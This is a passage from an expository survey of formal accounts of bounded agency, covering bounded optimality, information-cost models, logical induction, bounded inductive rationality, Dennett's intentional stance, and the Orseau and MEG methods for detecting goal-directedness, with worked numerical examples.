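Constant factors are unimportant in a general theory, but they can matter a great deal for a particular agent. A chess program that needs four times its allotted time will lose. Russell and Subramanian accept that their definition would be of little use if the constant factor k were enormous.

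### Charging for computation or limiting memory

*Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) describes two other ways to model a limited agent. One is to let the agent choose an algorithm and reduce its utility according to the algorithm's complexity, such as its running time. Suppose someone without a computer wins $1,000 if he correctly says whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 if he is wrong, and gets $1 if he passes. He would do well to pass on all but the easiest numbers. To represent his uncertainty, the model has to include impossible states in which a composite number is prime. Logical induction, a theory of probabilities for unproved statements, tackles this difficulty directly. The model also lets him pick the best algorithm without counting the computation needed to compare them, although the measure of complexity can include how hard an algorithm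 is to find.

Halpern and colleagues use this approach to derive a bias towards first impressions. For example, suppose that a restaurant is equally likely to be good or bad and that each review is right 70 per cent of the time. Judging the restaurant correctly is worth 1, and reading a review costs 0.02. A diner decides in advance how many reviews to read and then follows the majority:

| Reviews read | Chance of being right | Value after reading costs |
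|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.784 | 0.724 |
| 5 | 0.837 | 0.737 |
| 7 | 0.874 | 0.734 |

She should therefore read five. If three of those five praise the restaurant, she will judge it good even if the next twenty all condemn it. Stopping at five is the best use of her time, although it makes her look biased. To test whether this explains the bias in real people, one would have to measure how much time and effort reading takes them, separately from the behaviour being explained.

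The other way is to limit memory but not computation. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states, and it moves between them in response to what it observes. Halpern and colleagues gave automata a repeated choice between a safe action, which yields 0, and a risky one, which yields 1 in good conditions and −1 in bad ones. Conditions change with probability 0.001 in each round, and the automaton receives a noisy signal about them only when it takes the risky action. It moves up a state after a strong good signal, moves down a state after a strong bad one, and ignores weak signals. In its lowest state it takes the safe action but occasionally tries the risky one again.

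An agent that always knew the conditions would average 0.5 per round. An automaton with five states averaged more than 0.4, and one with two states averaged more than 0.15. Three bits are enough to store five states, so an agent with very little memory can do well in a world that changes slowly.

In resource-rational analysis, cognitive scientists also include in the utility function a penalty for the resources that thinking uses. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers have adopted the idea because the people AI systems should serve have limited cognitive abilities and may not even have rational preferences. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) proposes a single objective for AI systems with explicit limits on observation, action, computation and memory.

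### Choosing at random

Ortega and colleagues charge for information instead of running time. Their agent starts with a prior p(x), the probability that it would choose option x without deliberating, and deliberation turns this into a choice probability q(x). The agent maximises

Σ q(x)U(x) − (1/β) Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)).

The first term is expected utility. The second is a charge for moving away from the prior, and a larger β makes the charge smaller. The solution is

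q(x) = p(x)exp(βU(x)) / Σ p(y)exp(βU(y)).

As β falls to zero, the agent follows its prior, and as β grows, it approaches an ordinary utility maximiser. The same exponential rule appears in MEG, a measure of goal-directedness.

Suppose a man's habit is to go to his usual café with probability 0.9 and a better one with probability 0.1. The usual café has a utility of 0 and the better one a utility of 1. If β = 0.1, he goes to the better café with probability 0.11, so deliberation hardly changes his habit. If β = 5, the probability is 0.94. After subtracting the information penalty, this random choice is worth 0.551 to him, while always going to the better café would be worth 0.539. He therefore does better by randomising, which an ordinary utility maximiser never needs to do.

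The rule also describes a search. The man thinks of a café at random, following his prior, and accepts it with probability exp(β(U(x) − 1)). If he rejects it, he tries again. On average he makes 1.1 attempts if β = 0.1 and 9.4 if β = 5. The number of attempts depends on how much prior probability he gives to good options, so searching a million options need not take longer than searching ten.

Ortega and colleagues respond to the regress by denying that the agent calculates the trade-off between utility and deliberation. The agent tries to maximise U until something interrupts it at a moment it could not foresee. An outside observer can then describe the result as if the agent had maximised U minus a penalty. The drawback is that β has to represent every kind of limit, and a single number may not capture the difference between the mistakes of a hurried shopper and those of a forgetful one.

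### Whose utility function?

Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function as external to the agent. It defines the designer's problem, and the agent need not represent it. This makes sense for a mail sorter, which can put letters in the bins the post office wants without having goals of its own, but less sense for people, whom nobody designed for a purpose. Even if we say that evolution designed people to reproduce, someone who decides not to have children is not thereby failing by her own standards.

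Bounded optimality is also more useful for working out how to build a good agent than for deciding what counts as one. Russell and Subramanian define an agent separately, as any physical thing that we choose to describe by what it perceives and does. The second-best chess program is therefore as much an agent as the best. One could instead define degrees of agency by how close a program comes to the best one its machine can run, but then a weaker chess program would be less of an agent than a stronger one on the same machine.

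*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agency as pursuing goals under bounded resources, and suggests that an agent behaves correctly if it makes reasonable decisions given what it knows and can do. This standard is lower than optimality, so a poor chess player can meet it, but "reasonable" is much less precise than "optimal".

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, propose an objective that no designer has to supply from outside. Their agent, like Emmy, is part of its environment. It is a finite automaton inside a larger computation, much as a pattern of cells might be in Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which simple rules switch cells on and off. The environment always has more capacity than the agent, however large the agent is. The agent tries to maximise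 its "interactivity", which is

K(future) − K(future | past),

where "future" and "past" are records of its own inputs and outputs. K is the length of the shortest program that produces a record, and K(future | past) is the length when the program can also consult the past. An agent that repeats one action for ever has low interactivity because its future is simple. An agent that acts on coin tosses also has low interactivity, because its past doesn't help to predict its future.

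No general method can compute K, so Lewandowski and colleagues approximate interactivity by comparing the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. They prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this measure. In an experiment where agents observed only their own actions, a deep linear network sustained its interactivity, while the performance of a deep nonlinear network collapsed.

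The proof depends heavily on the choice of objective. If the predictor stops learning, it makes the same errors as its frozen copy, so its interactivity is zero by definition. An animal that already knew everything it needed to feed itself would score badly if it stopped learning, even though it might be living well. Lewandowski and colleagues describe their thesis that interactivity measures a capability for continual adaptation as speculative.

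### How tight can the bound be?

If a machine can run only one program, that program is bounded-optimal for any utility function. A mouse without memory can be optimal because its brain can't run a better program. The woman at the locked bakery is also optimal if we assume that she had no memory left to store which day it is closed.

Bounded optimality makes the triviality problem worse, because a theorist can adjust the bound as well as the utility function to fit any behaviour. Halpern and colleagues note that a suitable penalty on the number of states can easily make agents choose a particular automaton. In the model of Ortega and colleagues, choosing the utility function is enough, because any choice probabilities q that are positive wherever p is positive are optimal for U(x) = (1/β) log(q(x)/p(x)).

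A defender can reply that bounds are physical facts. An engineer can measure the speed and memory of the chip in a mail sorter, and Halpern and colleagues suggest that experiments could test a proposed cost of computation. This reply works well for computers, but a brain has no clear boundary between machine and program. If all its wiring counts as part of the machine, the brain can run only one program, so it is automatically optimal. If the wiring counts as part of the program, so many programs are possible that probably nobody's is close to the best.

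*General agents contain world models* (2025) avoids this difficulty by defining a bounded agent by its results. The definition has two parameters, a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n, which limits how complex the goals can be. On goals no deeper than n, the agent's chance of success can fall short of an optimal agent's by no more than a margin that δ determines, so a machine that can do almost nothing usually fails the test. But the test doesn't measure how much computation the agent uses, so an agent that uses a data centre does no worse than one that gets the same results with a pocket calculator.

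In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) accounts for economy by comparing systems across a range of budgets. He defines a system's "grasp" of a task as the set of performance levels it can reach within given limits on work and extra information. For example, a system that has to find a secret 20-bit string by testing candidates one by one may need 1,048,576 tests, but only 1,024 if someone tells it the first ten bits, so a fair comparison must limit hints as well as work.

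One chess engine may play better with little computation and another with a lot, so neither is better overall. The comparison also depends on what is included in the system and which operations count as work. Sunehag's agents can use some of their budget to prepare for later tasks, for example by building a table of chess endgames. An agent that does this may look inefficient in a single game but be efficient over a hundred.

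### Conflicting preferences

Bounded optimality requires a single number for the value of each program, so it does not help the man with two job offers. We could replace the single utility function with the committee of functions that represents his incomplete preferences. One program would then be better than another only if it did at least as well on every function and better on at least one. There might be many programs that no other program is better than, and no single best one.

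However, the theory can explain some incoherent behaviour in agents whose goals don't conflict. The car buyer, who judges each of three pairs of cars by a different feature, may have time to check only one feature per pair. If he checks the most informative feature each time, he may be running the best program available to him. His choices can still form a cycle, even though a single utility function over all three features determines which program is best.

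The same reasoning applies to protection against money pumps. Suppose that checking a trade for a trap costs a penny and falling into a trap costs £5. Checking every trade is worthwhile only if more than one trade in 500 is a trap. If traps are rarer than that, an agent running the best program would sometimes let a trader exploit it.

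## Standards for reasoners who cannot see every consequence of their beliefs

Limited computation affects what an agent believes as well as what it does. Suppose we ask a woman without a calculator whether 1,000,009 is prime. She sees no obvious factor but knows that most numbers of that size are not prime, so she puts the probability that it is prime at 25 per cent. This seems sensible, but it breaks a rule of probability: if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Since 1,000,009 = 293 × 3,413, the rules of arithmetic imply that it is not prime. She is certain of those rules, so probability theory requires her to be certain that the number is not prime.

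*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from uncertainty about the physical world. A person cannot work out how an unseen coin landed just by thinking, but could work out whether a given number is prime. Standard probability theory cannot represent logical uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

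The usual defence of probability theory is that anyone who breaks its rules would accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. The woman should regard 25p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if 1,000,009 is prime. A bookmaker who has worked out that it isn't prime can sell her that ticket and be certain of keeping her 25p. Her loss shows only that he knows more arithmetic than she does. The philosopher Ellery Eells objected in 1990 that a bookmaker needs only one logical fact that the bettor lacks, so avoiding every Dutch book would require omniscience.

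Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no program, however fast the computer running it, can compute probabilities that obey the usual rules and give every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1. With such a program, we could go through the sentences of arithmetic one at a time and accept each sentence or its negation, keeping the joint probability of everything accepted above zero. The result would be a complete and consistent set of answers to every arithmetical question, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out for any program. At best, a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on suitable probabilities, with no indication of how close the current guess is. Mercier and colleagues consider such guesses useless to finite beings.

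One could instead apply the rule about A and B only after the reasoner has proved that A implies B. Ian Hacking suggested something similar in 1967. This leaves open what she should believe before she has a proof. Someone who gave every sentence a probability of zero until she saw it proved would end up certain of every theorem, but she would never have a useful opinion in advance.

### Logical induction

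Garrabrant and colleagues keep the idea of a Dutch book but limit what the bookmaker can do. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true. A price of 25 cents means a probability of 25 per cent. Prices can change every day while a slow process publishes theorems. On day n, for example, it might publish every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

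A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. Its running time on day n can grow like n² or n³, or any other polynomial in n, but not like 2ⁿ. The strategy sets how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, depending on the prices so far. Let sᵢ(φ) be the number of shares of sentence φ that the trader buys on day i, with a negative number for sales, and let Pᵢ(φ) be the price. Let W be any assignment of 1 (true) or 0 (false) to the sentences that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. Under W, the trader's worth on day n is

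Σ sᵢ(φ)(W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)),

where the sum runs over all sentences and all days up to n. A trader exploits the market if, across all days and all such assignments, its worth has a lower limit but no upper limit. Prices meet the logical induction criterion if no trader exploits them, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. Once the theorem was proved, each share would be worth $1, so the trader would gain 50 cents every day, having risked only the money it spent before the proof. Traders can also profit without knowing what is true. If a sentence and its negation each cost 40 cents, buying both costs 80 cents and pays $1 whichever is true.

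If the market corrected the price of "1 + 1 = 2" after 1,000 days, the trader would gain at most $500 and would not have exploited the market. The criterion therefore allows the woman to be wrong about 1,000,009, and about any finite list of numbers. She fails it only if some efficient strategy could profit from her mistakes without limit.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Prices are hard to find because they depend on the trades, which depend on the prices. An example is the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents." Traders should buy it at any price below 50 cents, because it is then true, and sell it at 50 cents or more, because it is then false. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require strategies to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at low prices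 and sells at high ones must then do neither at some price in between. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this reasoning to many sentences at once.

Suppose one trader orders 10(0.7 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, so it buys below 70 cents and sells above. Another orders 10(0.4 − p) shares. If the first has twice the weight of the second, the price is 60 cents, because at that price, after weighting, the first buys as many shares as the second sells.

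The full algorithm covers every possible trader:

1. It gives each trader a budget and scales down any order that could exceed it.
2. It combines the traders into one large trader, bringing in another each day and giving less weight to those later in the list.
3. On day n, it searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

The large trader can never gain more than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1 in total. If any single trader could exploit the market, the large trader could too, because its orders include a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and the other traders can lose only a limited amount. So no trader can exploit the market.

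### What a logical inductor learns

The price of each sentence eventually settles. If it kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever. These settled prices obey the rules of probability, including a probability of 1 for every theorem.

A logical inductor also learns patterns before anyone has checked them. Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no general proof of this exists. Running the program on a particular input n proves the claim for that input, but this might take until day 2ⁿ. Yet the inductor's price on day n for the claim about input n approaches $1 as n grows. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures before Hardy could prove them.

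Where there is no pattern to find, the inductor learns the right frequency. If far-off digits of π are as unpredictable as they seem, it gives a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that such a digit is a 7. This holds only for very distant digits, something like the 2ⁿth on day n. A trader has time to calculate the nth digit by day n, so the inductor must eventually assign the correct probabilities to claims about that digit. Withstanding every polynomial-time trader is a lot to ask of a bounded agent, since polynomial running times include ones like n¹⁰⁰ that no real computer could manage. Garrabrant and colleagues note that allowing only faster traders would produce a less capable inductor that runs more quickly.

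"Logical Induction" describes its algorithm as impractical. The algorithm runs extremely slowly, and its guarantees hold only in the limit. The paper also proves that no program can calculate, for every theorem, how long the price the algorithm assigns it will take to come within a given distance of $1. Such a program could be used to test whether any sentence has a proof, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. No program can carry out that test for every sentence.

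A logical inductor also does not make decisions, and it cannot focus on the one conjecture that matters to someone's plans. An agent that used the inductor's probabilities to choose an action would face the same difficulty Emmy had with the two banknotes, when she had to judge an action she already knew she would not take.

Levine suggests using logical induction to predict other agents. Some programs cooperate only if they can prove, within a fixed amount of computation, that their opponent will cooperate. They treat an almost finished proof the same as no proof. A logical inductor could instead assign a probability that the opponent will cooperate and revise it while the search for a proof continues.

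### Agents that test promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, set a standard for choices instead of beliefs. Their agent faces an endless sequence of decision problems. In round t it picks one of a finite set of options and receives a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. It also gives an estimate eₜ of that reward. A hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward hₜ. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

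- No lasting overestimation: for any positive number ε, however small, the average of eₜ − rₜ over all rounds so far eventually stays below ε.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must keep testing it by taking the option it recommends. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of rₜ − hₜ over the test rounds, must fall without limit in the rounds where the agent rejects the promise.

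An agent that always estimated zero would meet the first condition but have no grounds for rejecting a hypothesis that promised 0.3 and delivered it. Always estimating 1 would satisfy the second condition, since no hypothesis can promise more, but the agent would overestimate unless it received the full reward. Together, the conditions raise its estimates to the level it has learned to achieve.

The theory does not define what the options an agent rejects would have paid, which matters when the reward depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can take 50p or a box, and the box contains £1 if the agent's program chooses the 50p and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent could not always take the better option, because if it knew it was going to take the 50p it would take the box, and if it knew it was going to take the box it would take the 50p. A boundedly rational inductive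 agent learns to take the 50p in almost every round, because a hypothesis that predicts 50p for doing so is always correct.

A common alternative in machine learning is to minimise regret, the difference between the reward received and the reward from the best option. In this problem, an agent that doesn't randomise has a regret of 50p whatever it does. Tossing a fair coin would reduce its expected regret to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues do not think rationality should require an agent to act at random.

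### A worked sequence

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account and bids either the reward it promises or its balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every account also gets a small allowance after each round.

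Suppose that in every round the agent can take 55p or a claim that pays £1 if a very distant binary digit of π is 1. One hypothesis, Sure, recommends the 55p and promises 55p. Another, Digit, recommends the claim and promises 90p. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at £1 and receives an allowance of 10p in each of the first eight rounds. The digits in rounds 1, 6 and 7 are 0, 1 and 0.

| Round | Digit's balance | Digit's bid | Agent's choice | Estimate | Reward |
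|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1.00 | 90p | claim | 90p | 0p |
| 2 | 20p | 20p | 55p | 55p | 55p |
| 3 | 30p | 30p | 55p | 55p | 55p |
| 4 | 40p | 40p | 55p | 55p | 55p |
| 5 | 50p | 50p | 55p | 55p | 55p |
| 6 | 60p | 60p | claim | 60p | £1.00 |
| 7 | £1.10 | 90p | claim | 90p | 0p |
| 8 | 30p | 30p | 55p | 55p | 55p |

In three tests Digit has promised £2.70 and delivered £1, so its record is −£1.70. The agent has estimated £5.15 in total and received £3.75, an average overestimate of 17.5p a round. It cannot keep overestimating at this rate, because every overestimate is paid for from the accounts and the allowance must shrink towards zero. But the allowance must shrink slowly enough that its total grows without limit, so that Digit can always eventually afford another test.

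If the digits are as unpredictable as coin tosses, Digit loses money on average whenever it outbids Sure. The agent therefore tests Digit less and less often, and ends up taking the 55p in almost every round. If the sure payment were only 45p, a hypothesis that promised 49p from the claim would earn more than it promised on average, and an agent that covered it would learn to bet on π.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. If it had only the same amount, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, so it would fail the coverage condition.

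### Dutch books and games

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these agents avoid Dutch books in the limit. Suppose that in every round the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least L. A hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts a reward of L never overestimates, so its record never falls below zero. The agent can therefore reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimates are at least L. Because the agent does not overestimate in the long run, its average reward must also reach at least L. So if the agent can keep its money by refusing a bookmaker's bets, the bookmaker cannot go on taking a fixed amount from it every round.

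But he might still take an unlimited amount in total. An agent that lost £1 in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would have lost £1,000 after a million rounds, an average of only 0.1p a round, and the average would keep falling. The logical induction criterion is stricter in this respect because it does not let any trader make unlimited gains from a limited risk.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when two such agents play a game repeatedly, they can come arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself. For example, take a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Each agent can guarantee itself only 0.2, by defecting, so the possible patterns include constant cooperation. The threat of later punishment doesn't explain this cooperation,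 because each agent cares only about the current round.

The proof makes cooperation stable by coordinating the agents' tests. When one agent tests the hypothesis that defecting yields a reward of 1, the other defects in the same round, so the test yields only 0.2 and the hypothesis fails. The theorem shows that such pairs of agents exist, but not that two agents built separately would learn to cooperate. It also allows very unequal results. For example, both agents might cooperate in half the rounds and only the first in the other half, giving the first an average reward of 0.3 and the second 0.8.

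### Can these standards define agency?

These standards suit bounded agents because they allow mistakes. An agent can start with incoherent beliefs and choices that fit no fixed utility function, as long as it learns from hypotheses whose predictions prove reliable. We may never find a bounded-optimal program, but Oesterheld and colleagues give a general method for building an agent that meets their standard.

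However, no finite record of behaviour can show whether a system qualifies. A program would qualify even if it chose foolishly for a million rounds before it began to run the auction properly, and it might not qualify if it ran the auction for a million rounds and then stopped learning. We could sometimes prove from a program's code whether it qualifies, but we cannot do this for people or animals, which also do not live for infinitely many rounds.

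Mercier and colleagues think Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead is not enough reason to dismiss every long-run guarantee. Statisticians often rely on such guarantees, but they usually know how quickly their estimates improve. The auction similarly limits overestimation at a known rate. In one version that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, accounts start at zero and hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) after round n. The average overestimate over the first 1,000 rounds can then be no more than about 0.012. Testing is much slower, because if other hypotheses keep bidding 0.5, the tenth hypothesis on the list cannot win an auction for more than 10²¹ rounds. One could define a finite version of the standard, but whether a reasoner met it would depend on how many rounds it covered and which hypotheses came first.

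The theory also takes the rewards as given, so the triviality problem arises again. If we choose the rewards to suit a program's behaviour, the program can qualify by always estimating 1. Like bounded optimality, the standard does not accommodate the man with two job offers.

Mercier and colleagues suggest exploring a more modest requirement, that someone who has learned both A and that A implies B should be certain of B. We could test this quickly. The woman meets the requirement if she stops thinking that 1,000,009 might be prime once we show her that it equals 293 × 3,413. But someone who never looked for factors could also meet it.

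## Agency as whatever a goal-based explanation predicts best

Daniel Dennett defines agency by how well we can predict a system's behaviour when we treat it as an agent. This definition lets us judge a system after watching it for a short time, unlike the long-run standards for bounded reasoners.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we would trace the electricity through its circuits, which would take far too long. From the design stance, we would follow its program step by step and assume that nothing breaks. From the intentional stance, we work out the best move given the computer's goal of winning and its information about the board, and predict that it will make that move. Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their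 designers to predict from the other two stances.

The same method works for people. We decide to treat someone as rational, work out what she ought to believe and want in her situation, and predict that she will do what best serves those wants. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of overhearing a woman on the telephone. Her caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will soon stop on the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. A Martian physicist who tracked every particle could predict this too, but only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the way.

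A lectern can be described as wanting to stay where it is and believing that it should therefore keep still. Dennett rejects this description, though it is accurate, because we already knew that the lectern would not move. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his other examples. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat the room when it is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the chosen temperature". A game-playing program is much easier to describe by its goal. The network that chose AlphaGo's moves consists of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal.

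Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, gives a reason for treating some of these cases differently. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensations. No single chemical explanation covers just those occasions, but a goal-based explanation unites them. The thermostat does not meet this condition, because one mechanism explains every time it closes its switch.

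The intentional stance suits bounded agents because it requires only that we can predict them well by interpreting them as rational. We start by assuming perfect rationality and lower our estimate when we see mistakes. A chess player usually has many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering, so we can do much better than chance without identifying the exact move. A car buyer whose preferences form a cycle is also fairly predictable, since he will probably come home with a car and won't pay more than he has to for it.

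Dennett thinks it is an objective fact how well the intentional stance predicts someone, but that there may be no fact about exactly what people believe when they deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs. His view leaves open how many mistakes we can allow before we should stop calling something an agent, and we need a way to compare explanations to answer that.

### Agents against devices

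Orseau and colleagues use Bayes' rule to compare two explanations of a system that receives a sequence of inputs x and produces a sequence of outputs y. One explanation treats the system as a "device", a rule that gives the probability of each output from the inputs and outputs so far. The other treats it as an "agent", which has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, but makes mistakes at some rate.

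The observer does not know which device or which agent the system might be, and so averages over the candidates. The probability of the outputs if the system is a device is

M_d(y | x) = Σ w_d d(y | x),

where d(y | x) is the probability that device d would produce these outputs and w_d is the weight that the observer gives this device in advance. The probability if it is an agent is

M_g(y | x) = Σ w_u π_u(y | x),

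where the sum runs over possible goals u, and π_u(y | x) is the probability that an agent with goal u would produce these outputs. If the observer starts with even odds,

P(agent | x, y) = M_g(y | x) / (M_g(y | x) + M_d(y | x)).

An agent with error rate ε takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other actions at random. Orseau and colleagues average the resulting probabilities over every error rate from 0 to 1. If each step has four possible moves and only one is best, the probability of ten best moves in a row is 1/11. The probability of a particular ten-move sequence with one mistake is 1/330. The mistake makes the goal a worse explanation, but the goal still gives the sequence a probability over 3,000 times higher than random choice does, which is 1/1,048,576.

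To test the method, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Reaching any one of the balloons was a possible goal. Each device was a rule that chose a move based only on the previous move and what was in the cell ahead. There are about 280 trillion such rules, not counting those that make random mistakes.

Devices can also explain a simple journey quite well. Suppose the triangle is already moving right and takes ten more steps to the right through empty cells, and this is the best route to the red balloon but to no other. The probability of these moves is 1/44 for the average agent and 1/286 for the average device, so the observer would be 87 per cent sure that the triangle is an agent. Longer or more complicated paths gave clearer results:

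| Path | Favoured explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 steps in circles | device | more than 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards the magenta balloon, then to the green one | agent that can change goals | 700 trillion to 1 |
| 100 random moves | device | 12 to 1 |

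The slow path to the blue balloon was stronger evidence of agency than the direct path to the magenta one. The blue balloon was hard to reach, so a device following a simple rule was unlikely to get there, even in almost twice the necessary time. An agent can therefore be inefficient and still easy to recognise.

The result for random moves is less informative, because the method assumes that the system is either a device or an agent and reports only which explanation predicts better. A rule that picked each direction with equal probability would have predicted the moves better than either average.

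When the triangle changed direction and went to the green balloon, a device explained its path about a trillion times better than an agent with one fixed goal did. Orseau and colleagues therefore used a "switching prior", which lets the agent change goals after step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This is 10 per cent after step 9 and 1 per cent after step 99. An agent that keeps the same goal throughout loses little, since its probability falls by at most a factor of 100 over those 99 steps. An agent that changes its goal at almost every step soon becomes an unlikely explanation. The prior allows for people who set out for the bakery, remember that it is closed and go to a café instead.

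Whether the observer classes a system as an agent depends on which goals and devices the observer considers. In principle, the observer could consider every device that a computer can simulate, giving more weight to shorter programs. But one such device would consist of a goal and a general program for working out how to achieve it, so describing a system as an agent could save no more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices that take a long time to compute, which increases the advantage of describing a system by its goal.

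### How much better than chance?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score instead of a choice between two categories. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's decisions. To calculate it for a given utility function:

1. For every level of expected utility that the system could achieve, find the most random decision rule that achieves it.
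2. From this family of rules, choose the one that best predicts what the system actually does.
3. Subtract the score that one would get by predicting every option with equal probability.

The family includes rules at every level of competence, so a system need not be good at achieving a goal to count as pursuing it. Choosing the most random rule at each level avoids assuming anything about the system except how well it does. In symbols,

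MEG(π) = max E[Σ (log π′(a) − log(1/n))],

where π is the system's actual decision rule and π′ is a rule from the family. The sum runs over the system's decisions, a is the action it takes and n is the number of options it has. The average of −log π′(a), known as the cross-entropy, is low when π′ predicts well.

In the main example, cheese appears to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse sees the cheese and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a single decision, the family consists of rules that choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βU), the exponential rule that Ortega and colleagues derived for agents that pay for information. Here β measures competence. The rule that best predicts the mouse satisfies

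e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8,

which gives β = ln 2. Its average score is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the score for guessing is ln(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19 nats, a nat being the unit of information for natural logarithms. The same calculation for other mice gives:

| How often the mouse gets the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
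| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The 80 per cent mouse scores little more than a quarter of the maximum. MEG measures the strength of the evidence from one trial, so the case for cheese-seeking grows with repetition. After a dozen trials, the observations would typically favour cheese-seeking over random movement by about ten to one.

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, since neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to any system that does worse than chance.

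They prove three properties of MEG:

- Replacing U by aU + b makes no difference unless a is zero. A simpler method that fixes β at 1 lacks this property. It would rate a mouse that always finds the cheese as more goal-directed if we doubled all the utilities.
- MEG is never negative, and it is zero if the system chooses completely at random. Its maximum is the sum of log n over all decisions, which a system reaches if it follows the only best decision rule or the only worst one.
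- MEG is zero for any goal that the system's decisions cannot affect.

The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options. One choice between two options can score at most 0.69, while ten such choices can score up to 6.93, so scores from different tasks are hard to compare.

The third property seems sensible, but it shows how MEG differs from Dennett's account. A football fan may wear the same socks to every match because he thinks they help his team. From the intentional stance, we can predict what he will wear by attributing to him a desire and a false belief. But his MEG for his team's winning is zero because the socks have no effect on the result. MEG uses the real effects of actions, whereas Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to have an imperfect model of its environment. The difference matters for bounded agents because many of their failures come from mistaken beliefs.

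### When the goal is unknown

Researchers may suspect that a video recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but not know how. They can then calculate MEG for every utility function over those preferences and take the highest result. In the mouse example, there are effectively only three utility functions to try, because the mouse can favour getting the cheese, favour missing it or be indifferent.

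This search is useful only if the researchers choose carefully what the utility functions can depend on. If the functions can depend on the system's own actions, the triviality problem returns, and every deterministic decision rule gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goal-directedness towards the effects of actions. For the same reason, they expect to learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text.

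A goal can also make a system look as if it values the means to that goal. Suppose a saver's bank balance is the only link between her decisions and whether she buys a house. MacDermott and colleagues prove that her MEG for the balance must be at least as high as her MEG for buying the house. An observer can therefore detect goal-directedness without waiting years to see what she does with the money, but can't tell from the score alone whether she wants the house or the money.

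MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in a small simulated world of 4 rows and 10 columns. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. It gets 10 points for being in a goal square, loses 10 in a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. In one experiment, they enlarged the goal region and measured agents that acted optimally:

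| Length of goal region in squares | MEG for the real reward | Highest MEG found for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
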